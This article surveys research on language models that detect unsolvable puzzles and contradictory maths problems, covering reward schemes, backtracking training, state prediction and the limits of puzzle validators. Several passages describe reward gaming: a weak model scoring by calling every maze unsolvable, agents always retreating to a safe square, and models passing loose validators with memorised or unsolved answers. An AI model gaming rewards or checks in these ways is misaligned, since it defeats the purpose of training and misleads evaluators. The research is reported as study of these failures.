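The models seldom answered "beyond my capabilities", though that option should have helped here. GPT-5.1 failed on 43 of the 50 solvable Game24 problems but gave that answer to only one of the 100 problems in the set. So in at least 42 cases it gave a wrong or unusable answer or claimed that a solvable problem was impossible. Across all the problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave that answer 3.4% of the time, GPT-5.1 2.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 0.1%. Gemini rarely needed it on the puzzles because it solved nearly all of them.

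Peng and colleagues also tested the models on two other types of puzzle. One was the 8-puzzle, a 3×3 version of the 15-puzzle, in which the parity argument from the first section determines whether an arrangement is solvable. Gemini 3 Pro detected 97% of the unsolvable arrangements and GPT-5.1 98%, but they solved only 43.6% and 28.9% of the solvable ones. A model could get such results by working out the parity, which is much easier than finding the moves, or by calling most arrangements unsolvable. The false-alarm rate, meaning the share of solvable arrangements that a model calls unsolvable, would help distinguish these explanations, but the available figures show only that it is at most about 56% for Gemini and 71% for GPT-5.1.

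The other type was Zebra Logic, in which the solver uses clues to work out who has which attributes. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 94.5% of the solvable puzzles and detected 91% of the unsolvable ones, so it wrongly called at most 5.5% of the solvable puzzles unsolvable. Gemini 3 Pro solved 65% of the solvable puzzles and detected 74% of the unsolvable ones. It had been nearly perfect on Hitori, another logic puzzle, so a strong result on one type of puzzle does not reliably predict the result on another.

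### Contradictory maths problems

Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 detected a smaller share of the unsolvable maths problems than of any type of puzzle, and GPT-5.1 did worse only on Hitori. Gemini 3 Pro solved 95% of the ordinary competition problems but detected only 21.2% of the contradictory ones, or about 10 of 47. DeepSeek-V3.2 detected about 19 and GPT-5.1 about 20, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few problems. For Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, though, the gap between maths and puzzles is much too large to be due to chance.

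To make the contradictory problems, Peng and colleagues started with real competition problems that a DeepSeek reasoning model could solve. The model planned a contradiction, either by adding a condition that conflicted with the rest or by breaking a step in the reasoning. A language model then rewrote the problem in the same style. In one of the resulting problems, N is the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. The task is to find Q + R, where Q and R are the quotient and remainder when N is divided by 1,000.

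N is 5694, since 1694, 5194, 5614 and 5691 are all multiples of 7. Q is 5 and R is 694, so Q + R is 699. The altered problem also says that N and Q + R leave the same remainder when divided by 7, which is false because 5694 leaves 3 and 699 leaves 6. A solver can reach 699 without using this false condition.

This may be the main reason for the gap. In a blocked maze, each route the model tries runs into a wall. In the altered maths problem, the usual method produces a sensible number, so nothing looks wrong unless the model checks the extra condition. Familiarity could make this worse. The test problems are based on the 2024 and 2025 competitions, which a model may have seen in training, and it may answer the original problem instead of the altered one. That would be silent correction, as when the Gemini models filled in the game's missing rules.

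The labels are also less certain than for the puzzles. No solver can check most of these problems, so Peng and colleagues first asked a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to find the contradiction. If it failed, they showed it the plan and asked again. They then checked the test problems by hand. Some may still be solvable on a reasonable reading, and a model that solved them that way would be marked wrong. Mislabelled problems could lower the detection rates, though they would have to be very common to explain a drop from over 90% to 21%.

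Comparing the models' wrong answers with the answers to the original competition problems would help distinguish between these explanations. If Gemini 3 Pro usually gave the original answer, it was probably ignoring the added condition or recalling the old problem. Testing the models on newly written problems, altered in the same way, would show how much of the effect comes from memory.

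## Training models to report contradictions and track states

Researchers can reward a model for saying that a problem has no solution, train it on failed attempts along with the point it should have gone back to, or train it to predict the full state after every move. Each method suits a different kind of fault. Only the first has results on unsolvable problems, and the evidence for the other two comes from solvable ones.

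### A reward for saying "unsolvable"

Peng and colleagues, who built UnsolvableQA, used the same methods to make a training set of 637 problems, 348 solvable and 289 unsolvable. They trained small open models on it with a reinforcement learning method they call UnsolvableRL. The method builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each problem (12 here) and a program scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

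| Answer | Reward if solvable | Reward if unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +1 | – |
| Wrong solution | 0 | 0 |
| "Unsolvable" | −0.5 | +1 |
| "Beyond my capabilities" | λ(τ − β) | λ(τ − β) |

In the last row, β is the share of the group's answers that are correct, τ is a target accuracy, and λ sets the size of the reward. The reward for giving up is positive when β is below τ and negative when β is above it. Peng and colleagues raise τ steadily from 0.4 towards 1.0, because an improving model would soon pass a fixed target, and the reward for giving up would then always be negative.

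Suppose a model writes five answers to a solvable Game24 problem, with τ = 0.4 and λ = 1. One answer is correct, so β is 0.2 and the reward for giving up is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The mean reward is 0.14 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The advantage sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer.

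| Invented answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct expression | 1 | +1.76 |
| Expression that makes 22 | 0 | −0.29 |
| Expression that uses a number twice | 0 | −0.29 |
| "Unsolvable" | −0.5 | −1.31 |
| "Beyond my capabilities" | 0.2 | +0.12 |

The −0.5 penalty for calling a solvable problem unsolvable is meant to stop a weak model from calling everything unsolvable. Let *p* be the model's estimate of the probability that a problem is unsolvable, and ε its success rate on solvable problems. The average reward is (1 − *p*)ε for trying to solve the problem and *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) for declaring it unsolvable. With ε = 0.1, trying is better when *p* is below 37.5%. Without the penalty, that threshold drops to about 9%.

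The penalty doesn't completely remove the incentive to call every maze unsolvable. Of the 159 mazes in the training set, 59 (37%) are unsolvable. A model that can't solve any maze earns nothing by trying, but it earns an average of about 0.06 per maze by calling them all unsolvable.

### Results for two small models

The table gives the percentage of solvable problems each model solved, followed by its detection rate on unsolvable ones.

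| Problem type | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-1.7B before | Qwen3-1.7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game24 | 81.0 / 17.0 | 94.5 / 99.0 | 78.0 / 23.0 | 84.0 / 100.0 |
| Hamiltonian cycle | 37.5 / 57.0 | 41.1 / 94.5 | 22.9 / 28.0 | 20.8 / 88.0 |
| Hamiltonian path | 37.0 / 56.5 | 55.0 / 96.5 | 14.0 / 33.0 | 27.0 / 85.0 |
| Hitori | 34.5 / 6.5 | 63.5 / 94.5 | 8.0 / 21.0 | 11.0 / 59.0 |
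| Maze, easy | 32.7 / 55.6 | 96.5 / 98.9 | 0.0 / 85.6 | 0.0 / 95.2 |
| Maze, hard | 13.3 / 64.5 | 65.8 / 89.0 | 0.0 / 80.0 | 0.0 / 79.0 |
| Competition maths | 67.9 / 14.8 | 69.6 / 40.4 | 38.3 / 21.2 | 35.4 / 28.7 |
| Average | 43.4 / 38.8 | 69.4 / 87.5 | 23.0 / 41.7 | 25.5 / 76.4 |

Qwen3-4B improved on every type of problem. It solved 96.5% of the open easy mazes, so it wrongly called at most 3.5% of them unsolvable. On Hamiltonian cycles it solved only 41.1%, which leaves room for many more such errors, but it often responded that it could not find a solution instead of calling the problem unsolvable. Correct answers and these admissions together made up 94.6% of its responses to cycle problems. Even if all the other responses wrongly called a network unsolvable, the error would affect only about 11% of the solvable networks.

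The smaller model's results are weaker than its average detection rate suggests. It still solved no mazes and called most of them unsolvable, as expected from the reward calculation above. On Game24, however, it learned to distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters also improved, from 15.9% to 51.3% on solvable problems and from 34.6% to 58.9% in detection.

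Peng and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by training versions with and without the unsolvable problems and the penalty. These runs lasted 120 steps instead of 320.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 / 38.8 | 23.0 / 41.7 |
| Solvable problems only, no penalty | 57.7 / 62.6 | 22.2 / 68.8 |
| Solvable problems only, penalty | 65.2 / 44.4 | 26.5 / 4.2 |
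| Both kinds, no penalty | 60.6 / 84.8 | 21.6 / 85.0 |
| Both kinds, penalty | 62.6 / 81.5 | 24.2 / 74.2 |

With the penalty and only solvable problems, the answer "unsolvable" could be penalized but never rewarded. The 1.7B model almost stopped giving it, and its detection rate fell to 4.2%. When training included unsolvable problems, the penalty lowered the 4B model's detection rate by about three points and raised its accuracy by two. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many false alarms the penalty prevents, which Peng and colleagues do not report. Making the penalty harsher helped little. After 40 steps, changing it from −0.5 to −2 lowered detection from 75.8% to 69.4% and raised accuracy by less than a point.

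Peng and colleagues conclude that models cannot learn to detect unsolvable problems without training on some. Training on solvable problems alone cut Llama's detection rate from 34.6% to 4.1%, which fits their conclusion, but it raised Qwen3-4B's rate from 38.8% to 62.6%.

### When giving up pays too well

The reward for answering "beyond my capabilities" could encourage a model to give up too often. β counts this answer as not correct, so each use lowers β and makes the next use more rewarding. This did not happen with Qwen3-4B, which gave up on only 6.9% of the test problems. When the target τ was fixed at 0.4 instead of rising, the model gave up on 4.4%, with an accuracy of 66.1% and a detection rate of 90.6%, so the rising target made only a small difference.

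Other models have had a similar problem. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to find its way through mazes. The network earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0.4 for walking to a safe square close to the start, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. Under both GRPO and a similar method, it soon learned to go to the safe square every time. Once nearly all of a model's attempts end the same way, they earn the same reward, so training has almost no differences in reward to learn from.

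Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with another objective:

(1 − *c*) log *p*(success) + *c* log(1 − *p*(error))

Here *c* is the value of the safe option. As the chance of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training keeps pushing the model to solve the task. On competition maths, a version of Qwen3-4B trained this way with a high *c* cut its errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Another Qwen3-4B model was tested on Minesweeper, where a player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines. It won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% after training that rewarded only wins.

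The mazes in this study always had a route to the goal, so the network was learning to recognize when a task was too hard for it. A model with only this training might answer "I don't know" to both impossible and difficult puzzles.

### Finding contradictions or learning the generators' habits

Some of the improvement under UnsolvableRL probably came from changes in how the model reported its results. Across the five versions in the ablation table, Qwen3-4B solved between 81% and 90.5% of the solvable Game24 problems, so its skill at the puzzle changed little. Its detection rate on the unsolvable problems ranged from 12.5% to 97%, and was 92% in a version that had never trained on an unsolvable problem. Apparently the model could already search for an expression and fail to find one, and training changed what it wrote after a failed search.

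*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that larger reasoning models could recognise flaws in unanswerable questions but still failed to decline them. Failure to report recognised flaws does not explain everything, however. In Hitori, Qwen3-4B detected at most 20% of the unsolvable grids after training only on solvable problems, and at least 71% when training included unsolvable ones.

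A model could also score well by learning how the generators work. The program makes solvable networks by laying down a complete route and adding extra connections, and unsolvable ones by inserting obstacles such as dead ends. A model that looks for those obstacles would be right to call a network with one unsolvable, but it would miss impossible networks that have none. The Petersen graph, for example, has no Hamiltonian cycle, even though each of its ten points has three connections and it contains no dead end or bottleneck.

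The model might be able to spot an added obstacle without following a route through the maze, so spotting one may not show that it can follow a route. Many maze programs always leave certain squares open. If this generator does too, a wall on one of those squares would be enough to reveal that someone had added an obstacle.

The two puzzles outside the training set offer only weak evidence of a general skill. On the 8-puzzle, where solvability depends on parity, Qwen3-4B's detection rate rose from 0% to 15.8%, while the 1.7B model reached 1%. On Zebra Logic, Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 69% to 87%, but it solved only 8.8% of the solvable puzzles, so it may have been calling most of them unsolvable. These results suggest that the models learned a few checks suited to the training puzzles and became more likely to say "unsolvable". A fairer test would use familiar puzzles from a different generator,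 including networks like the Petersen graph.

The reward also does not depend on the reason for the verdict, so a false reason gets the same +1 as a correct one. The check was prompted, so the results do not measure unprompted detection.

Peng and colleagues ran the main training only once, but repeated runs can produce very different reporting habits. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times on a number puzzle much like Game24. The model already tended to admit failed attempts before this training, which rewarded only solving the puzzle. Across the 20 runs, the model solved between 34% and 49% of puzzles and admitted between 25.7% and 90.3% of its failures. In one experiment, ten runs continued from the same saved halfway point with different random choices, and their final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

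UnsolvableRL rewards the report directly, so its detection rates should vary less than this. When Feng and colleagues tied a fixed phrase to an explicit cue in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. But UnsolvableRL does not reward naming the right fault or pointing out a problem without being asked, and those habits could vary a lot between runs.

### Training on failed steps

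A model's own moves can lead to a dead end even when the puzzle has a solution. Suppose a row of a 4×4 Sudoku reads 1, 2, 3 and a gap, and the model has already written a 4 lower down in the gap's column. The grid breaks no rule yet, but no digit fits the gap, so the puzzle can't be solved until the model goes back and removes the 4.

Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, trained small models to go back in this way. Worked solutions usually leave out the failed attempts, so a model that learns from them rarely sees how to recover. In this method, called Pyligent, the model numbers its steps. On each turn it can add a step, give a final answer, or return to an earlier step and state a reason. Training proceeds as follows:

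1. The model learns from correct solutions, which teach it the format and give it a reasonable chance of proposing a good next step.
2. It continues from different points in those solutions, at first near the end and later nearer the beginning, while an exact checker marks the branches that fail.
3. Each failed branch becomes a training example in which the right response is to return to the step where the branch began, with the checker's reason. The model trains on these together with the successful branches, and the cycle repeats.

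After the model goes back, a program deletes the failed steps from its context and can leave a short note about what went wrong, so the model is less likely to repeat the mistake. In the tests, the model itself has to decide when to go back.

| Task | Model | Trained on correct solutions only | Pyligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | Qwen3-0.6B | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 82% |
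| 4×4 Sudoku, hardest level | Qwen3-4B | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld | Qwen3-4B | 29.4% | 50.4% |

In the hidden graph, the model sees only the exits from its current point and may not discover a wrong turn until several moves later. It backtracked about twice per puzzle on average, and 48% of the time it returned to exactly the point where it had gone wrong. This is good evidence that a model can learn to recover from wrong turns when the task requires it.

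In Blocksworld, returning to an earlier step seems to explain only a small part of Pyligent's gain, which is 21 points in the paper's table but 13 in its abstract. Pyligent solved nearly 700 problems that the comparison models did not, and going back helped with only about 11% of those. Much of the gain may have come from having more training examples. In Sudoku, extra training on failed branches made the Pyligent models' returns more accurate but usually lowered the number of puzzles they solved.

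This kind of training could help with dead ends and with a model's own illegal steps. It would not help with a board that starts with two white kings, because there is no earlier step to return to. The models also had no way to answer that a puzzle was impossible. A natural next experiment would be to add that answer and some unsolvable puzzles, since a model that correctly rules out every branch has proved that no solution exists.

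### Training on the state after every move

Going back is useful only if the model tracks its current state correctly. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model directly on the state makes it better at solving Rubik's Cubes, in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch on 3.6 million scrambled cubes. Each network received the colours of the 54 stickers and had to produce a shortest solution. It received no update on the cube between moves, so it had to track the changes internally.

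In ordinary training, the network learned only to predict the next move. In joint training, 54 extra outputs also had to predict the colour of each sticker after every move, and the researchers added the two losses:

*L* = *L*(moves) + *L*(state)

*L*(state) is the average prediction loss over the 54 stickers. Another version of the network first learned to predict states after random moves, and then to solve cubes. Finally, Gupta and colleagues trained each network with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a solved cube and 0 otherwise. They counted a test cube as solved if the network's solution was at most three moves longer than the shortest one.

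| Training | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 16.9% |
| States first, then moves | 23.5% | 27.9% |
| Moves and states together | 25.7% | 29.6% |

For the first column, the networks trained on half of the cubes, and GRPO then used the other half. Each figure is an average over five training runs, which differed by much less than the gap between ordinary training and the other two versions. Joint training is the fairest comparison because it used the same cubes and solutions as ordinary training, while practising on random moves required extra data. Joint training had most of its advantage before reinforcement learning, which added 3.9 points to its score and 2.2 points to the score of the network trained only on moves.

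The networks trained on states also seem to have used what they learned. Probes could read the cube's state from their activations more accurately. When Gupta and colleagues edited the activations to represent a different cube, as in the Othello-GPT experiments, these networks more often chose a move that suited the new cube. When a fixed amount of data was split between predicting states and predicting moves, accuracy in the longest training runs was highest with only an eighth of the data used for states.

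This kind of training could reduce errors in updating a state, such as leaving the rook on h1 after castling. It might also help a general model place the kings correctly when it reads FEN, which would prevent some false alarms, but Gupta and colleagues worked only with cubes.

Training a network to predict the cube's state would not by itself teach it to recognise a cube with one twisted corner. Turning a face moves the stickers of such a cube exactly as it does on a normal one, so a network could predict every colour correctly and still keep looking for a solution. To detect that none exists, it would also have to add up the corner twists. Every cube in the study was solvable, and the networks could output only moves. A follow-up could add twisted cubes and an "unsolvable" answer, then test whether the networks trained on states learn to use that answer sooner than those trained only on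 moves.

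## What rule checkers and solvers can prove

A verifier is a program outside the model that applies the rules of a game exactly. It can catch faults that a model misses, but it checks only the rules programmed into it. A verifier that only counts stickers will accept a Rubik's Cube with one twisted corner, and one that only counts pieces will accept a chess position that no game can reach.

### Five kinds of check

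The table lists common checks, roughly from the cheapest and weakest to the most expensive and strongest.

| Check | Input | What a pass establishes | A fault it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The text of a state | The text describes a board, deal or grid | Two white kings | One pass over the text |
| Counts and duplicates | One state | No piece or card appears too often | A pawn on the first rank | One pass over the state |
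| Local rules | One state | The state breaks none of the programmed rules | A bishop that could not have got to its square | Usually a few passes |
| Replay | A starting state and a list of moves | The moves are legal and lead to the final state | An impossible starting state | One step per move |
| Exhaustive search or logic solver | A starting state, the rules and a goal | A solution exists, or none does | A mistake in the programmed rules | Can grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle |

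How strong a check has to be depends on the game. For a poker deal from one pack, checking for duplicates is enough, because any set of different cards can be dealt. In chess, a position can pass the first three checks and still be impossible. If the game record is available, replaying it can prove that the position is possible, because legal moves from the standard starting position lead only to legal positions. But a user who pastes in a single FEN string provides no moves to replay.

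### The conditions a chess library tests

python-chess' *Core* is the reference page for the main module of a chess library written in the programming language Python. Loading a FEN string into the library tests only its syntax. A board with two white kings loads without an error, and the program carries on under rules that the page calls "pseudo-chess". To find the fault, the user has to call a separate function, `is_valid()`, which rejects a position in any of these cases:

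- The board is empty, or a side has no king or more than one.
- A pawn stands on the first or eighth rank.
- A castling right is invalid, for example because the rook has left its corner.
- The *en passant* square is on the wrong rank or occupied, or the pawn that supposedly just advanced is missing.
- The player who has just moved is in check.
- The player to move is in a check that no single move could have given, such as one from three pieces at once.
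- A side has more material than legal play can produce.

A position that fails any of these tests cannot arise in ordinary chess, so the conditions are necessary. They are not sufficient, and python-chess warns that passing them does not imply that a position is reachable. This one passes:

`4k3/8/8/8/8/8/1P6/B3K3 w - - 5 60`

White has a king on e1, a bishop on a1 and a pawn on b2, and Black has only a king. Neither king is in check, but no legal game can reach this position. A bishop can enter the a1 corner only through b2, and the pawn there has never moved. White's original bishops started elsewhere, and a promoted bishop would also have had to pass through b2 on its way from the eighth rank.

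The library also accepts the position from the first section whose half-move counter was 3 instead of 0, since none of the conditions compares the counters with the board. It also accepts the rotation-test example in which black rooks on a3 and e8 both check a white king on e3. The library tests for two long-range pieces giving check along the same line, but these rooks attack along different lines.

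The verdict can also depend on the library version. *Source code for chess* (Fiekas) gives the code of version 1.11.2, which has separate flags for too many pawns and too many pieces, but none for the combination. A side with eight pawns and two queens exceeds neither limit, even though legal play cannot produce it, because getting a second queen requires promoting a pawn. The current documentation describes a single test for material that legal play cannot produce, which should catch this case.

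These gaps affect research that treats "valid" as "legal". Bhosale and colleagues used the library to test the chessboards their image generators produced, and counted a valid board as a sign of generalisation if it was not in the training data. Some of those new boards may be unreachable. An ordinary board diagram also doesn't show whose turn it is, so a checker must assume which side is to move before it can test whether the other side's king is illegally in check.

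The library's basic function for making a move, `push()`, does not check whether the move is legal. `push_san()` and `push_uci()` reject illegal moves, but they accept a null move, which passes the turn without moving a piece. A verifier that replays moves with these functions has to reject null moves separately, or a model could skip a turn whenever it had no good move.

### Why reachability is hard to decide in chess

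A program can prove that a position is reachable by finding one legal game that leads to it, but to prove that a position is unreachable, it has to rule out every possible game. Searching forwards from the starting position would take too long, because Bhosale and colleagues put the number of valid boards at about 10⁴⁴. A computer that examined a billion of them per second would need more than 10²⁷ years.

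Searching backwards is not much better. In the example with the bishop on a1, Black's king must have made the last move, from one of five neighbouring squares. It may have captured nothing on e8, or a queen, rook, bishop or knight. If we ignore the counters, this gives 25 possible previous positions. Each of those has its own possible predecessors, and undoing captures keeps adding pieces to the board. The search can never reach the starting position, because the bishop stays on a1 and the pawn on b2 in every earlier position. A person who notices the pawn can see this immediately, but the program would have to work through an enormous number of positions to establish it.

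A programmer could add rules for bishops in corners and for other known patterns. Each rule would catch some unreachable positions, but no known short list catches them all. A chess verifier therefore needs a third verdict besides "reachable" and "impossible". It should return "unknown" when it has neither a game that reaches the position nor a proof that no such game exists.

### Validators for nine puzzles

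Utsho and colleagues wrote a checking program, or validator, for each of the nine puzzles in their 2026 study. They used these programs to score six reasoning models: GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen Plus. The prompts explained the rules and required an answer in a strict format, such as a list of moves. The validators checked only this final answer, not any reasoning the model wrote.

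For puzzles with moves, the validators replay the moves. In the water-jug puzzle, the model submits only action names, such as "Pour A to B", and the program calculates the amounts. A model might calculate that the jugs hold 3 and 5 litres when they hold 3 and 4, as in the first section. The validator checks only whether the plan ends with the target amount in either jug, so it cannot detect that mistake directly.

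One validator is slightly looser than the puzzle's rules. In Checker Jumping, red checkers at one end of a row have to swap places with blue ones at the other. Reds move only right and blues only left, either into an adjacent gap or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. The program tests that there is a checker to jump over, but not its colour. This is harmless because no accepted solution can contain a jump over a checker of the same colour. When a red jumps over another red, the gap ends up to the left of two adjacent reds. No blue can jump over both, so those two reds and everything to their right are stuck. Tracing the moves backwards shows that they cannot all be in their final places already.

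The Sudoku validator takes a completed grid and, optionally, the original puzzle and a map of the regions. For a standard puzzle, it works as follows:

1. It checks that the grid has nine rows of nine cells and divides it into nine regions of nine cells.
2. It checks that every cell contains a digit from 1 to 9, with blanks allowed or forbidden according to its settings.
3. It compares the grid with the digits given in the puzzle.
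4. It looks for repeated digits in every row, column and region.

The program also handles other grid sizes and irregular regions, and its running time grows only with the number of cells. It needs no answer key, because it accepts any correct completion. But some optional settings let a model pass without solving the puzzle. If the program doesn't compare the answer with the original puzzle, a model could return the same memorised grid every time. A model could also return the puzzle unsolved if blanks are allowed. A grid with blanks may even be impossible to complete despite having no repeats, like the 4×4 Sudoku in the previous section in which no digit fitted the gap.

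### A cube validator that counts colours

The Rubik's Cube validator takes a starting state and a target state, each written as a string of 54 stickers, and a list of moves. It checks that both strings have the right length and contain only the six colours. An optional test checks that there are nine stickers of each colour. The validator then rejects any move that is not one of the 18 standard face turns, simulates the turns, and compares the result with the target.

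Utsho and colleagues write that the checks on the strings detect impossible cubes. But no check tests the corner twists, the edge flips or the parities, so the 11 in 12 random reassemblies that are unsolvable would all pass. The program also does not check that the stickers form real pieces. A corner with both white and yellow stickers would pass if the totals were right, though those colours are on opposite faces of a standard cube.

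Even without the missing tests, the validator cannot accept a false solution when the target is a solved cube, because no simulated turns can solve a twisted cube. It would mark every answer wrong, including a correct statement that the cube is unsolvable. The simulator in the River Crossing dispute had the same problem with six pairs. The validator can accept an impossible cube only if the target is also impossible. For example, if the start and target strings describe the same cube with one twisted corner, an empty list of moves passes.

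This flaw probably did not affect the published results. According to the paper, the input for each cube problem was a scramble sequence, so every cube was solvable. The flaw would matter if users typed in cubes themselves. The program would then have to identify the 20 movable pieces and calculate the three conserved quantities from the first section, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. Unlike the conditions in the chess library, this test is complete, since every cube that passes can be solved.

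### Results by puzzle and difficulty

Each puzzle had five or six levels of difficulty. Utsho and colleagues recorded a valid solution as a pass and a readable but wrong answer as a failure. They used "collapse" for answers that were incomplete or that the program could not read, so some collapses may be formatting errors.

| Puzzle | Easier levels | Harder levels |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All models solved Levels 1–2 | All but Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed at Level 4 |
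| Water jugs | All solved Levels 1–3 | Only Gemini 3 Pro solved Level 4, and none solved Level 5 |
| Boolean satisfiability | All solved Levels 1–2 | Most failed from Level 3, but GPT-5 Pro passed everything up to Level 6 |
| Graph colouring | Strong results at Levels 1–3 | Sharp decline at Levels 4–5 |
| Rubik's Cube | All solved Levels 1–3 | Failures began at Level 4, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved Level 6 |
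| River Crossing | Frequent collapses from Level 2 | Only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable |
| Checker Jumping | Several models collapsed at Level 2 | GPT-5 Pro lasted longest |
| Sudoku | Only Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro solved Level 1 | No model solved a higher level |

The ninth puzzle was cryptarithmetic, in which the solver replaces letters with digits to make a sum work. The models' average pass rate on it was moderate to high. Across all the puzzles, GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Nearly half of Kimi K2 Thinking's answers were collapses. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

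The levels are hard to compare across puzzles. A model given the scramble can solve the cube without tracking its state, by writing the scramble backwards and reversing each turn. If the scramble is R, U, F2, then F2, U′, R′ solves the cube, and the validator would accept that answer. The cube scores, which look impressive next to the Sudoku scores, may therefore measure careful copying more than planning.

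The average pass rate fell most steeply between Levels 3 and 4, but a model with the same small error rate on every move would show a steep drop too. This casts doubt on the proposal by Utsho and colleagues that genuine step-by-step reasoning should get worse gradually and that a sudden drop would point to pattern matching. Their own formula puts the chance of completing *L* moves without an error at about *p*ᴸ, where *p* is the probability of getting each move right. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so with *p* fixed at 99%, the chance of success is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven and less than 1% for nine.

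The results can also prove that some of the puzzles were solvable, because a validator passes only real solutions. The satisfiability problems that GPT-5 Pro solved, for instance, must have had solutions. But when every model fails, as on the water-jug puzzle at Level 5, the validator's output alone doesn't show whether the puzzle was difficult or impossible. The greatest-common-divisor rule from the first section would settle that question immediately. For a puzzle without such a rule, someone has to search the possible states.

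### Four missionaries, four cannibals and a two-seat boat

A river-crossing puzzle is small enough to search by hand. Four missionaries and four cannibals want to cross from the left bank to the right in a two-seat boat that cannot travel empty. The cannibals must not outnumber the missionaries on either bank or in the boat, unless no missionaries are there. Efimova proves that the crossing is impossible by sorting the permitted states into groups.

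A state consists of the people on the left bank and the position of the boat. If all four missionaries are on the same bank, the cannibals can be divided between the banks in five ways, which gives ten arrangements because the missionaries can be on either bank. If missionaries are on both banks, each bank must have equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals, since otherwise the missionaries on one bank would be outnumbered. That adds three arrangements, with one, two or three of each on the left. The boat can be on either bank in all 13 arrangements, so there are 26 permitted states.

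The next table starts with everyone on the left and follows every permitted crossing. Both columns show who is on the left bank, with M for missionaries and C for cannibals.

| Boat on the left | Possible results of one crossing, with the boat now on the right |
|---|---|
| 4M 4C | 4M 3C, 4M 2C or 3M 3C |
| 4M 3C | 4M 2C, 4M 1C or 3M 3C |
| 4M 2C | 4M 1C, 4M 0C or 2M 2C |
| 4M 1C | 4M 0C |
| 3M 3C | 2M 2C |

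The same people can undo any crossing by rowing back, so the table also contains the return trips. From 2M 2C, for example, the boat can return only to 4M 2C or 3M 3C. Every return trip leads to a state in the first column.

From the starting state, the group can therefore reach only 11 states, five with the boat on the left and six with it on the right. In all of them, at least two missionaries are still on the left. Swapping the two banks gives another 11 states, including the goal.

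The remaining four states are each isolated. In two of them, the boat is on a bank with nobody to row it. In the other two, the four missionaries have the boat and the four cannibals are on the opposite bank, where one or two arriving missionaries would be outnumbered. The 26 states therefore form six separate groups, and the start and the goal are in different groups.

A program can verify this proof with at most 55 checks, without searching for a solution. From each of the 11 states, it tries the five possible boatloads (one or two missionaries, one or two cannibals, or one of each) and confirms that every permitted trip leads to another of the 11.

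The proof is short partly because it treats all missionaries as interchangeable, and all cannibals as well. The version with four named pairs has 92 permitted states. Since the two versions have the same limits, the 26-state proof also shows that four pairs cannot cross in a two-seat boat.

With three missionaries and three cannibals, the crossing is possible. Efimova gives this solution, which begins on the left:

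1. Two cannibals cross, and one returns.
2. Two cannibals cross, and one returns.
3. Two missionaries cross, and one returns with a cannibal.
4. Two missionaries cross, and a cannibal returns.
5. Two cannibals cross, and one returns.
6. The last two cannibals cross.

A checker confirms it by replaying the 11 trips and testing both banks after each one. This works whether or not other solutions exist. This puzzle has three other shortest solutions, and the version with three named couples has 486 in total. Replay accepts all of them, whereas a grader with a single reference answer would reject nearly all.

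### Why "no solution" usually costs more

Proving that a puzzle is impossible takes more work than checking a solution, because the proof has to cover every path instead of just one. The difference grows quickly with the size of the puzzle. In Checker Jumping with ten checkers of each colour, the shortest solution has 120 moves, and there are about 3.9 million ways to arrange the row. With twenty of each colour, the shortest solution has 440 moves, and there are about 5.7 trillion arrangements. Checker Jumping is solvable at every size, but for an unsolvable puzzle with that many states, a list like the one for the missionaries could be far too long to write down.

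Some impossibility proofs are short because a simple rule covers every reachable state, as with the even amounts in the 4- and 6-litre jugs or the corner twists of a cube. Face turns can take a cube with one twisted corner to 43 quintillion states, but the proof doesn't require examining them. With such a rule, proving impossibility can take less work than checking a long solution, but it is harder when no rule is known.

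Logic solvers can often find a proof without listing every possibility. Suppose *x* and *y* are statements that can each be true or false, and a puzzle imposes four conditions:

- *x* or *y*
- *x* or not *y*
- not *x* or *y*
- not *x* or not *y*

A SAT solver might begin by guessing that *x* is true. The third condition then forces *y* to be true and the fourth forces it to be false, so *x* must be false. But then the first condition forces *y* to be true and the second forces it to be false. This contradiction doesn't depend on a guess, so the puzzle has no solution.

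With two statements, it would be just as easy to try all four combinations, but 50 statements have more than 10¹⁵. Modern solvers turn each contradiction into a new condition, which can rule out a huge number of combinations at once. Many can also output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

Even so, a written proof that no solution exists may be enormous. If a set of conditions has a solution, the solution is a short proof that it can be solved, because a checker can test it against each condition in one pass. Mathematicians do not know whether every unsolvable set of conditions also has a reasonably short proof, but most researchers expect that some do not.

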